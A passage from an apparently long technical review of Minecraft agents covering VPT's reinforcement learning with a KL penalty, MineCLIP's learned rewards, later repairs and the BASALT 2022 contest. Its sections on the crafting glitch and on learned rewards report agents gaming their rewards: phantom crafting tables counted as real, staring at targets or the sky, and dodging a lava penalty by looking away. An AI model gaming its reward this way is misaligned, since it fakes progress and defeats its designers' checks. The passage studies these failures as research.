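of its value. An agent that has just made an iron pickaxe therefore gets almost no encouragement from a diamond it will find eight minutes later, and the table has no reward in between, apart from any coal or torches still owed. To get through this stretch, the agent presumably has to be in the habit of digging already. RL can then strengthen the episodes in which it happens to find a diamond quickly.

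Pretraining made the task learnable, but the agent still needed a lot of practice. In one experiment, it played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 1.3 million). That is about 233,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the video used for pretraining, and about 2,100 times the frame limit in the main MineRL contests. The experiment took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, with the CPUs mostly running copies of Minecraft.

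### A penalty for moving away from human behavior

RL can also erase skills learned in pretraining. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on one can overwrite another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Minecraft, this could happen to iron smelting. The pretrained policy never completed the whole sequence of steps leading to an iron ingot, but it had learned from videos of players using furnaces, so it may have had some ability to smelt if it had the materials. At the start of RL, the agent gets rewards only for the earliest skills, such as chopping wood. Training that strengthens those skills may overwrite the unused ability to smelt before the agent first has iron ore.

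To prevent this, Baker and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting policy and added a penalty to the training objective:

ρ · KL(π_pretrained, π_θ).

The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given situation it is

KL(π_pretrained, π_θ) = Σ_a π_pretrained(a) · log[π_pretrained(a) / π_θ(a)],

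summed over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate.

Suppose that in some situation the original policy opens a furnace 10% of the time. If RL reduces this to 5%, the divergence is only about 0.02. If RL reduces it to 0.1%, the divergence is about 0.37, almost 18 times as large. The agent can therefore change its habits with a modest penalty, but the penalty is much larger if it nearly eliminates something the original policy did. This helps preserve skills that have not yet had a chance to earn a reward.

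The penalty also replaces the usual way of getting an RL agent to explore. Researchers often add an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many actions. For a policy with N possible actions and entropy H,

KL(π_θ, uniform) = log N − H(π_θ),

so raising the entropy means staying close to a policy that picks every action equally often. In VPT, such a policy would almost never attack for long enough to break a log. The team used the human-like policy as the reference instead. When the agent has no idea which action is best, the penalty pulls it towards what a player might do. OpenAI gave the same reason in its announcement: imitating people is probably a much more useful way to explore than acting at random.

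A strong penalty kept the agent from improving its reward, while a weak one failed to protect its skills. The team therefore began with ρ = 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration. After about 4,000 iterations,

ρ = 0.2 × 0.9995^4,000 ≈ 0.027.

The penalty halved roughly every 1,400 iterations. With longer training, it would in principle have faded enough for the agent to do whatever earned the most reward, but training stopped with the penalty at about 14% of its original strength, so human behavior still had some influence on the policy.

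The team took the idea of penalizing the agent for diverging from a frozen imitation policy from AlphaStar. This supports the continuity reading, since even the part of VPT that connected pretraining and reinforcement learning came from an earlier system.

### Where each agent stopped

| Starting condition | Approximate average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Near 0 | Occasional sticks |
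| Pretrained policy | 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model, no KL penalty | Early items only (at most 4) | Crafting table |

The agent with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which is easier than chopping wood but very inefficient. Each stick was worth only 1/16 of a point.

The agent that started from the pretrained policy learned to make stone tools and mine iron ore. Everything in the wood and stone tier plus three blocks of ore is worth a reward of 12, so a reward of 13 is about what an agent would get for those and a little coal. The agent never learned to smelt the ore. Baker and colleagues thought the pretrained policy was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials, which would have left RL with almost no successes to reinforce.

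Only the early-game model reached diamonds. Everything before the first diamond is worth 24 points, so an average of 25 suggests that the agent usually got most of the way to a diamond, with some episodes going further and others ending earlier. It also learned to explore caves, mine in efficient patterns, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burn its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready to make iron tools.

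Before RL, this model had never made even a wooden tool in the team's tests. Imitation alone got it as far as crafting tables, and RL from random weights did not get an agent even that far, but imitation followed by RL reached the end of the chain. The absorption reading predicts this pattern. Like the earlier fine-tuning on house-building, the result also suggests that the pretrained network contained knowledge that did not show in its ordinary play. The early-game clips covered only five minutes of each video, so much of what the model knew about smelting and mining for diamonds probably came from the full 70,000 hours.

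A policy that played better before RL was not necessarily a better starting point. The team also tried starting from the model fine-tuned on contractors' house-building, which could already make stone tools. In preliminary experiments with somewhat different rewards and settings, this model's reward rose faster at first. After about 800,000 episodes, however, the early-game model had slightly overtaken it and was showing signs of smelting iron. Building a simple house from wood, sand and dirt doesn't require a furnace, so cloning that behavior may have made smelting less likely. AlphaGo's developers had seen something similar. Their imitation network played worse than their RL network but was a better source of moves for search.

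### The crafting glitch

It is less obvious why training on five-minute clips from the start of games helped an agent smelt iron. The early-game model may have reached the ore sooner and more often, giving it more chances to try. A story published four years later suggests that a flaw in the reward also contributed.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of AI systems that surprised them, describes a glitch in Minecraft's recipe book, a menu from which players choose items to craft. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the materials appeared in the crafting grid, the item appeared in the inventory without having been crafted. The agent couldn't use this phantom item, but it spent no materials, and the reward function counted the item as real.

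The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without a working table for making a wooden pickaxe. According to Dharna and colleagues, this happened when the VPT researchers applied RL directly to the pretrained policy, but not when they applied it to the early-game model. The researchers attributed the difference to the early-game model's stronger habit of crafting properly. An agent that often makes real tools earns much more from them than from a phantom table, so it gains little by returning to the glitch even if it rediscovers it.

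That part of the story fits the results, but another part conflicts with them. Dharna and colleagues report that the glitch was the suspected main reason the agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But in the 2022 paper, the agent trained from the same starting policy mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore a real crafting table, so the glitch cannot have stopped that agent at the first table. The story may concern a different run, or the agent may have sometimes used phantom items and sometimes real ones. The glitch itself probably happened, since Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, but neither paper explains the discrepancy.

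If the glitch did affect the published run, the score of 13 is harder to interpret. Phantom items may have added a few points. More importantly, the agent might have gone further if the reward function had checked whether items were real. In that case, the difference between 13 and 25 would partly reflect which agent found the glitch, and the experiment would exaggerate how much RL needed the additional round of early-game cloning.

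### Comparison with human players

The team compared the finished agent with contractors who had been asked to make a diamond pickaxe.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent made an iron pickaxe more reliably than the contractors did. Roughly a quarter of the agent's iron pickaxes led to a diamond, about the same as the contractors' 15/57 (26%). The agent fell behind at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in about one in eight cases after finding a diamond, compared with 12/15 (80%) for the contractors. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, and the agent made the pickaxe so rarely that RL had few successes to learn from.

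Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at crafting iron pickaxes and mining diamonds, which is fair if "human" means these contractors. The job advertisement did not require Minecraft experience, although many of the contractors had presumably gained a lot by playing for the project. The agent had practiced this one task for the equivalent of 27 years. The contractors also had 20 minutes for the task, but the percentages count only what they obtained in the first ten, so they had less reason to hurry than the agent.

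The paper also compares the result with earlier agents that used simplified controls and found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes. It leaves out the winner of the introductory track at the 2021 MineRL contest, which had found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. VPT was therefore new for reaching its diamond rate with a mouse and keyboard and in less time, and for going on to make the pickaxe, rather than for the rate itself.

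### What happened without the penalty

When the team trained the early-game model without the KL penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, roughly 7% of the full training run. The agent collected logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already obtain before RL, but never learned to make a wooden pickaxe. With the penalty, the same starting policy went on to obtain diamonds.

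The researchers concluded that RL had erased the later skills while improving the first four. Their explanation is plausible, since the agent stopped exactly where forgetting would be expected to stop it, but this evidence is indirect. A stricter test would be to give the trained agent iron ore, fuel and a furnace, and see whether it smelts less often than it did before RL.

The agents with and without the penalty also differed in other ways. At the normal learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The team therefore tried five learning rates and reported the result from the best one, which was less than a sixth of the normal rate. They suspected that the penalty, besides preserving skills, stops the policy from changing too much in a single update early in training, when the value function is still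 unreliable. The penalty also replaced the entropy bonus, and the listed settings mention an entropy bonus only for the agent with random weights. The agent without the penalty thus seems to have had nothing to encourage exploration.

The experiment shows convincingly that the penalty mattered, but not how much of its effect came from remembering old skills, keeping updates stable or exploring sensibly. The result still matters for the absorption reading because it shows that starting from a pretrained policy was not enough to benefit from it. With ordinary RL, most of the advantage disappeared within the first tenth of training. Pretraining and RL worked together only when the penalty kept the new policy close to the pretrained one.

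### Was the task impossible without pretraining?

Baker and colleagues' abstract says their method can handle tasks that are "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning". OpenAI's announcement was more careful, calling even the much easier sequence from logs to a crafting table "nearly impossible" for RL from scratch. The experiment supports the more careful claim for a particular kind of RL and way of playing the game.

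The VPT team tried only one RL algorithm, with a standard entropy bonus, on the agent with random weights. An algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar situations, or learns to predict the consequences of its actions, might have explored better. For example, DeepMind's DreamerV3 later learned to collect diamonds without human data, though with easier controls.

The controls matter at least as much. The 2021 contest winner roughly matched VPT's diamond rate with no human dataset and less than a sixth of the practice, after its programmers had simplified the actions and written a more detailed reward. The agent that started from random weights and used a mouse and keyboard didn't get past the first log. Human knowledge made the search manageable for both the contest winner, through the design of its actions, and VPT, through video. An advantage of video is that nobody has to work out useful actions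 for every new game or program.

VPT still relied on a reward designed by people. Every starting condition used the same item sequence, so the reward doesn't explain the differences between them. It also gave the agent with random weights a generous chance by rewarding the very first log. But the team had written the route to diamonds into the reward, so the successful agent didn't discover by itself that iron leads to diamonds. The result is therefore little evidence of how pretraining and RL would do on a task whose steps nobody has listed.

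The main results also come from one training run per condition. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between an agent that can't collect logs and one that makes iron pickaxes in four out of five episodes, but it could more easily explain part of the gap between 13 and 25. Progress depends on rare discoveries, such as the first few successful attempts at smelting, and a second run from the pretrained policy might have discovered smelting. Outside researchers could retrain the released models, but not with anything like 56,000 processors, so nobody has repeated the full comparison.

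Training two more agents would have helped the team test the three readings. One would have started RL from a policy cloned only on the contractors' recordings, with no web video. Comparing it with the early-game model would have shown whether RL needed internet-scale pretraining or only a few thousand hours of human examples, as one would expect under the continuity reading. The other would have learned to make diamond pickaxes purely by imitation. The team had recordings of contractors attempting this task, sometimes successfully, but used them only to measure human performance. Because the team trained no agent on those attempts, the experiment shows that RL greatly improved the pretrained policy, but not how much well-chosen demonstrations could have improved it.

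## MineDojo and rewards learned from YouTube

The VPT team could reward its agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe because the steps are common knowledge and the game tracks what a player is carrying. It is much harder to write a reward for "build a haunted house with zombie inside", one of the goals in MineDojo. Fan and colleagues therefore used YouTube to learn the reward. They trained a model called MineCLIP to score how well a short video clip matches a sentence, then used RL to train agents to raise that score.

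### Simulator, tasks and knowledge base

MineDojo's simulator extends the software from the MineRL contests. It uses the same observations and actions for every task, and it lets agents enter the Nether and the End, two dangerous worlds beyond the ordinary one. Besides the screen image, an agent can receive data such as its inventory, its position and the contents of the 27 block-sized spaces around it. The controls include single commands for crafting and equipping items, which makes them much easier to use than VPT's mouse and keyboard.

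The task suite has 1,581 programmatic and 1,560 creative tasks, each with a description in English. The simulator can automatically check success in programmatic tasks, such as harvesting wool or fighting a zombie. These tasks cover survival, harvesting, toolmaking and combat, and many reuse a template with different terrain or starting equipment. Creative tasks have no automatic check. The team wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with GPT-3.

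The knowledge base contains more than 730,000 narrated videos, 6,735 pages from the Minecraft wiki and over 340,000 Reddit posts. Only the videos and their transcripts played a part in the reported training. The wiki has detailed crafting recipes, which could help an agent plan, but the team left it and the Reddit posts for later research. The team also used only a sample of the video. MineCLIP trained on 640,000 clips of at most 16 seconds each, or no more than

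640,000 × 16 / 3,600 ≈ 2,800 hours.

That is about 1% of the 33 years in the collection. VPT's policy trained on about 25 times as much.

### How MineCLIP learned to match video with text

To build the training set, the team searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. Around each match they took a passage of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and paired it with 8 to 16 seconds of video centered on a random moment in the passage. They relied on players usually talking about what they are doing, but players also joke, greet viewers and describe what they did yesterday, so many passages don't match their clips.

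MineCLIP has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of 512 numbers. The text encoder processes the passage, and the video encoder converts 16 evenly spaced frames from the clip separately, then combines the results into one list. The team tried combining them by averaging, which ignores the order of the frames, and with a small attention network, which can take order into account. Most of MineCLIP came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. The team retrained only the last two layers of CLIP's image and text encoders and trained the new parts that combine the frames. This took eight V100 processors, compared with 720 for VPT's policy.

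Training used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. Suppose a batch contains several clips with encodings v_1, v_2, … and their transcripts with encodings t_1, t_2, …. The loss for clip i is

L_i = −log [ exp(v_i · t_i / λ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · t_j / λ) ],

where v_i · t_j measures the similarity between clip i and transcript j, and λ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates high similarities from low ones. The fraction is the probability of picking the right transcript for the clip out of all those in the batch. A second term does the same in the other direction, picking the right clip for each transcript.

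For example, take a clip of a player milking a cow and a batch with only three transcripts. The clip has a similarity of 0.3 with its own transcript, 0.2 with one about shearing sheep and 0.1 with one about mining iron. If λ = 0.1, the probability of the right match is

e^3 / (e^3 + e^2 + e^1) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.67,

and the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the probability becomes 0.94 and the loss falls to about 0.07.

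The loss depends only on whether a clip is closer to its own transcript than to the others, so the score doesn't have to rise as a player makes progress on a task. For example, a clip of somebody looking at a cow from across a field and one of somebody milking a cow may both match a sentence about cows far better than a sentence about iron.

### Turning the score into a reward

While an agent plays, MineCLIP compares its last 16 frames with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with several other goals, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". This produces a probability P_G that the frames show the right goal. With N goals in the comparison, the reward is

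r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0).

With four goals, random guessing would give a probability of 0.25, so a probability of 0.70 earns the agent a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.20 earns nothing.

With this small adjustment, agents successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of episodes, compared with none when the raw P_G was the reward. One likely reason is that a raw probability gives the agent a small reward at every step whatever it does, and killing the cow ends the episode and therefore the rewards.

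In tasks with stationary targets, such as finding a portal, the agent learned to stare at the object without moving closer. The team therefore rewarded the change in probability,

r_t = P_{G,t} − P_{G,t−1}.

Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to P_{G,T} − P_{G,0}, so the agent earns nothing by standing still and looking. But with this version, the success rate was 0% on hunting cows and 7.6% on milking them. With MineCLIP, the researchers didn't have to write a reward for every task, but they still had to find out which formula suited which kind of task.

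The agents alternated between learning with PPO, the same basic algorithm as in VPT, and self-imitation, which is behavioral cloning on the agent's own best attempts. The program saved episodes that succeeded or scored unusually well and trained the policy to predict the actions it took in them. The policy processed the screen with MineCLIP's image encoder, whose weights were frozen. Training also discouraged abrupt changes in the action probabilities, because an agent that jerks the camera produces video unlike the footage on YouTube, which makes MineCLIP's scores unreliable.

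### The twelve-task experiment

Fan and colleagues tested agents on eight programmatic and four creative tasks, none of which involved crafting. At each step the agent chose from 89 actions: 81 camera turns, six movements, "use" and "attack". It started with the right tool, such as shears or a diamond sword, and in the animal tasks it started near the animals. The team trained one agent for each group of four tasks, repeated the training three times, and tested every agent in 200 episodes per task.

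Some comparison agents learned from a hand-written reward that used information unavailable to MineCLIP, such as the exact distance to the animal. Others were rewarded only for success. The table gives success rates in percent, and the first two columns also show the spread across the three training runs.

| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 |
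| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 |
| Fight spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 |
| Fight zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 |
| Fight zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | – | – |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | – | – |
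| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | – | – |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | – | – |

These results are for the attention version of MineCLIP. Agents that used the averaging version did far worse with animals but better with zombies (72.3%) and portals (89.8%). Agents that used the original CLIP as their reward failed at all eight programmatic tasks, so training on Minecraft video was essential in this experiment.

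The learned reward clearly helped, since agents rewarded only for success almost never milked or killed a cow. But the results varied a lot between runs. The success rate for milking cows was 64.5 ± 37.1%, which two runs at about 91% and a third at about 12% would give.

The paper calls the learned reward competitive with the hand-written one, partly on the basis of a paired t-test on the eight programmatic tasks. The test gave p = 0.40, from which the researchers concluded that the two rewards are comparable. But a high p-value doesn't show that two things are equal. The hand-written reward was ahead by 7.4 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 8.2, so

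t = −7.4 / 8.2 ≈ −0.90.

The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 27 points worse than the hand-written reward to 12 points better. With only eight tasks, the test could easily have missed a large difference. The average also combines very different results, since the learned reward did 35 points better on hunting cows but 40 points worse on shearing sheep.

On the programmatic tasks, the agents with the MineCLIP reward also received a bonus when the simulator registered a success, and self-imitation saved every successful episode. They therefore still used the automatic check that a learned reward would ideally make unnecessary. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) notes this difference, as its own agents trained without any such information. The bonus alone achieved almost nothing with cows, so it doesn't explain those results, but it was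 enough for agents to beat spiders almost half the time.

### Who judged the creative tasks

The creative tasks had no bonus and no automatic check. MineCLIP's score was the whole reward and also the measure of success. This made the test circular, because an agent that learned to score highly without doing the task would count as a success.

To check MineCLIP's scores, the team asked people to assemble 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each of the four tasks. MineCLIP then classified the episodes using a threshold that a clustering program derived from its scores. For the attention version, the F1 measure, which penalizes both false successes and missed ones, was between 97.4 and 100 out of 100. On five more complicated activities, with 50 YouTube clips of each, it ranged from 95.9 for riding a minecart to 63.7 for building a house.

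MineCLIP could therefore recognize these four outcomes very well in a fixed collection of recordings. Training an agent on the score is a harder test, because the agent keeps searching for whatever raises the score, including odd views that may not appear in any collection. Recognizing success also isn't enough to guide an agent towards it. The original CLIP scored 98.4 at recognizing oceans, but agents trained with it as the reward found one only 9.9% of the time.

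### New surroundings and new tasks

The team also tested the agents in 27 combinations of unfamiliar terrain, weather and lighting. Their success rate fell from 83.5% to 55.9% at hunting cows and stayed at about 65% at milking them. Agents with the original CLIP image encoder fell much further, from 72.7% to 16.7% at hunting and from 90.0% to 29.2% at milking. This suggests that training on YouTube videos improved the agents' vision as well as their reward. However, the team had trained those agents by imitation instead of RL, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

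Another experiment trained one agent to do all twelve tasks by cloning successful episodes from the earlier training. It sheared sheep in 73.5% of episodes, up from 12.1%, and milked cows in 91.5%, but its success at hunting cows dropped to 46.8%. Cloning can apparently make an agent more reliable at some tasks once RL has produced successes to copy.

When the team asked this agent to hunt a pig, which it had never done, it succeeded 1.3% of the time. After further RL with the MineCLIP reward, it reached 46.0%. A new policy trained from scratch to hunt pigs, with the same reward, image encoder and amount of practice, stayed at 0%. On collecting string from spiders, the agent with further RL reached 36.5%, and a policy trained from scratch reached 12.5%. To learn quickly, the agent therefore needed relevant habits as well as a good reward and good vision. VPT got such habits from video.

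### Later tests of the MineCLIP reward

Two other teams have since trained agents with the released MineCLIP model. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline for an improved version called CLIP4MC. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its rewards with those from newer models. The success rates, again in percent, differ greatly from the original ones.

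| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | 31 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | 20 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 9 |
| Fight spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | 11 |

The 2023 results reverse the original contrast between hunting cows and shearing sheep. The 2026 figures are low partly because Chen and colleagues left out self-imitation, which had helped a great deal in 2022, and tested each of three agents in only five episodes. Even so, the table shows that the 2022 success rates depend heavily on parts of the training setup other than the reward.

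The wording of the goal may also matter. The original prompt was "milk a cow", while Jiang and colleagues used "obtain milk from a cow in plains with an empty bucket". *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer reward models, which gave contradictory rewards for the same behavior when the instruction was reworded.

Hunting is difficult because the animal runs away after the first blow and the agent has to chase it. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) showed that the reward didn't rise steadily as an agent walked up to a cow. Agents therefore tended to watch their target from a distance, much as the original team had seen with portals. When Jiang and colleagues used the official model to train agents to hunt chickens, the agents kept looking at the sky, which apparently scored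 well, and never killed a chicken. The researchers blamed transcripts that didn't match the video.

The short window is another limitation. If the simulator advances one game tick per step, 16 frames cover

16 / 20 = 0.8 seconds

of play, whereas the 16 frames in a training clip covered 8 to 16 seconds. Such a window can show that the agent is hitting a cow or digging a hole. It can't show whether the agent dug the same hole a minute ago, or whether ten minutes of work have brought it closer to a diamond. Fan and colleagues suggested breaking a long task into written steps and giving them to MineCLIP one at a time, but they didn't test this.

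Rewards based on similarity may also reinforce the wrong behavior. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took videos that matched an instruction and altered them, such as by cutting off half of the task or swapping the order of two steps. The altered videos still scored highly. In three simpler games, agents trained on such scores often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The researchers argue that rewarding failure does more damage than overlooking success, because the agent settles for easy behavior that is already rewarded. They tested related models rather than MineCLIP itself, but their findings fit the behavior of the staring agents well.

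### Repairs and replacements

CLIP4MC keeps MineCLIP's architecture and changes its training in two ways. Jiang and colleagues first built a cleaner set of 640,000 clips, with new transcripts and a filter for passages that don't match the picture. They then used the size of the target on the screen as a rough measure of progress. If the target in a clip is small, training sometimes treats the clip as a mismatch for its own transcript. The probability of this is

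P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − s/τ),

where s is the share of the image that the target fills and τ is a cutoff. A distant cow therefore ends up with a lower score than a near one. Success at hunting cows rose from 11.6% to 39.8%, and at hunting chickens from 0% to 26.1%, while the easier tasks changed little. Cleaner data alone gave 17.3% and 15.3%, with large differences between runs.

Jiang and Lu extracted more information from MineCLIP without changing its weights. They modified the image encoder to estimate where a target, such as a cow, is in the picture, and rewarded the agent for making the target appear large and keeping it near the center. MineCLIP's weights evidently already contained information about the target's location, but the original reward made poor use of it.

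Both repairs rely on the human insight that getting closer to an animal is usually progress. This helps with hunting but not with digging a hole or building a house. The hand-written rewards of 2022 already used the same idea, measuring the distance to the animal directly. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft project, also lists a distance reward alongside the MineCLIP score.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the similarity score with a computer program. GPT-4 wrote the program, studied the agent's failures and revised the code. People can inspect a program like this, unlike MineCLIP's score. In one case, the agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then avoided the penalty by constantly looking up or down, and GPT-4 added a rule against that too. Using MineDojo's simplified controls, the final agent obtained diamonds in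 36.5% of attempts.

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model from Google, to pick which of two screenshots was closer to the goal. They used these choices to train two small reward models, one that scores a single image and one that estimates whether the agent has made progress since an earlier image. Agents with this reward milked cows in 95% of test episodes, compared with 38% for a hand-written reward, and hunted them in 52%, compared with 58%. On test pairs from the four Minecraft tasks, Gemini picked the right screenshot 76% to 82% of the time and MineCLIP 39% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MineCLIP, which learned from video rather than single images, but Gemini was clearly more accurate here, even though nobody had adapted it to Minecraft.

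A reward can also cover a whole attempt. *MVR* (2026) describes an earlier robotics method, RoboCLIP, that compares the video of a complete episode with the instruction and gives a single reward at the end. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team had Gemini score video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against written criteria, which the team had adjusted to agree with human preferences. Scoring whole attempts removes the 16-frame limit, but a single score at the end gives the agent less guidance along the way. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) aims for frequent rewards instead. It trains a small network on top of general vision and language models to predict rewards from images.

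MineDojo's tasks have remained useful as a test. SIMA 2 had never trained on Minecraft, but it completed at least some of its attempts at 26 of 50 tasks. People new to the game succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks.

### Where the internet data entered

| | VPT | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from online video | The policy | The reward and the image encoder |
| Video used in training | About 70,000 hours | At most 2,800 hours |
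| Extra information needed | Recorded actions from paid players | Transcripts |
| Source of the RL reward | A hand-written list of items | MineCLIP, plus a success bonus where available |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 89 simplified actions |
| Longest task | Diamond pickaxe, up to 10 minutes | Short tasks without crafting |

VPT learned from video what players tend to do, so its agent already had useful habits when RL began. MineDojo learned from video what activities look like, and its agents had to discover by practice which actions produce them. MineCLIP doesn't need key presses, so it didn't matter that the videos lacked them. This approach also let people state a goal in words, which had barely worked with VPT's captions.

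This discovery, however, depends on chance. MineDojo's agents started with a bucket in hand near a cow, only a few correct actions from success. An agent that started from random weights and used VPT's mouse and keyboard controls would probably have gained little from the MineCLIP reward. MineDojo therefore doesn't show that a learned reward can replace a pretrained policy.

MineDojo's results fit the absorption reading only broadly, because pretraining came before RL but mainly supplied the goal and the vision rather than the behavior. The continuity reading also has some support because Fan and colleagues cite earlier robotics projects that had trained models on online video to score behavior. They described VPT as complementary to their work and proposed fine-tuning its policy with the MineCLIP reward, so that both the agent's habits and its goals would come from YouTube. Neither team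 ran that experiment in 2022, although STEVE-1 later combined the two models differently.

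## What outside researchers found with the released models

OpenAI published the weights of its VPT models and many of the contractors' recordings, which let researchers with much smaller budgets test whether the policy was useful for tasks other than making a diamond pickaxe.

### The BASALT 2022 competition

The first big test was MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks), a NeurIPS 2022 contest on tasks whose success is hard to define in code. An agent had three minutes to find a cave, five to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, five to build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, and twelve to build a new house in the village's style without damaging anything. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent took its picture by pressing Escape, which ended the game on that view.

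*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 63 teams took part in the competition. The organizers gave them the VPT models, recordings of people doing each task, and a baseline agent made by fine-tuning VPT on those recordings with behavioral cloning. The organizers also retrained the finalists' agents, for up to four days on one K80 graphics processor and with at most ten hours of human feedback, so no team could win by buying more computing power.

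The tasks had no reward function, so people did the judging. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. From 3,049 usable comparisons, the organizers calculated a rating for each agent with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. They then rescaled the ratings within each task:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where x is the agent's rating and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings for that task. A score of 0 is therefore average for the field, which included two expert human players and an agent that pressed buttons at random.

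| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
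| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winning team, GoUp, used a fine-tuned VPT model mainly to walk around. The team trained image detectors on thousands of pictures it had labeled by hand to recognize caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops. Once the agent had found a suitable place, a script written by the team controlled it. To build the house, the script ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door.

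Instead of training a policy, UniTeam ran the human recordings through VPT and stored the network's internal representation of each moment. During a game, its agent looked up the stored moment most similar to the present one and copied what the human had done next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations had become too different. The third team, voggite, trained a small new policy on VPT's representations and gave extra weight to rare but important actions. It also wrote some rules by hand, such as one that made the agent climb down and take the picture after pouring out the water bucket.

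Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, came closer to the approach the organizers had hoped for, improving VPT with a reward learned from human preferences. Both won research prizes, but their average scores were −0.36 and −0.38, about the same as the cloning baseline. On the absorption reading, RL should have improved on cloning here. But four days on one old processor gave these teams a tiny fraction of the practice the VPT team had needed, so the contest is weak evidence for or against that reading.

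The sponsors had also offered a $100,000 "Blue Sky award" for a large improvement. AIcrowd, the contest's host, announced in *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* that the award would go to any agent that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks, meaning that judges preferred it to human players at least half the time. Nobody appears to have won it. The best score by any agent on any task was 1.21, well below the weaker human's 1.94, and the organizers list only the ordinary awards, which total $20,000. In *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which presents the contest's recordings and judgments as a dataset, the organizers confirm that no agent had matched human players after two years of BASALT.

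They also broke the judgments down into more specific questions. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures, faults that a program checking only for a waterfall would have missed.

VPT made it much easier for contest entries to get around the Minecraft world. Every entry in 2022 could do this, and they differed mostly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The pretrained policy handled walking and digging, but people still had to provide much of the plan.

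### Which part of VPT was useful?

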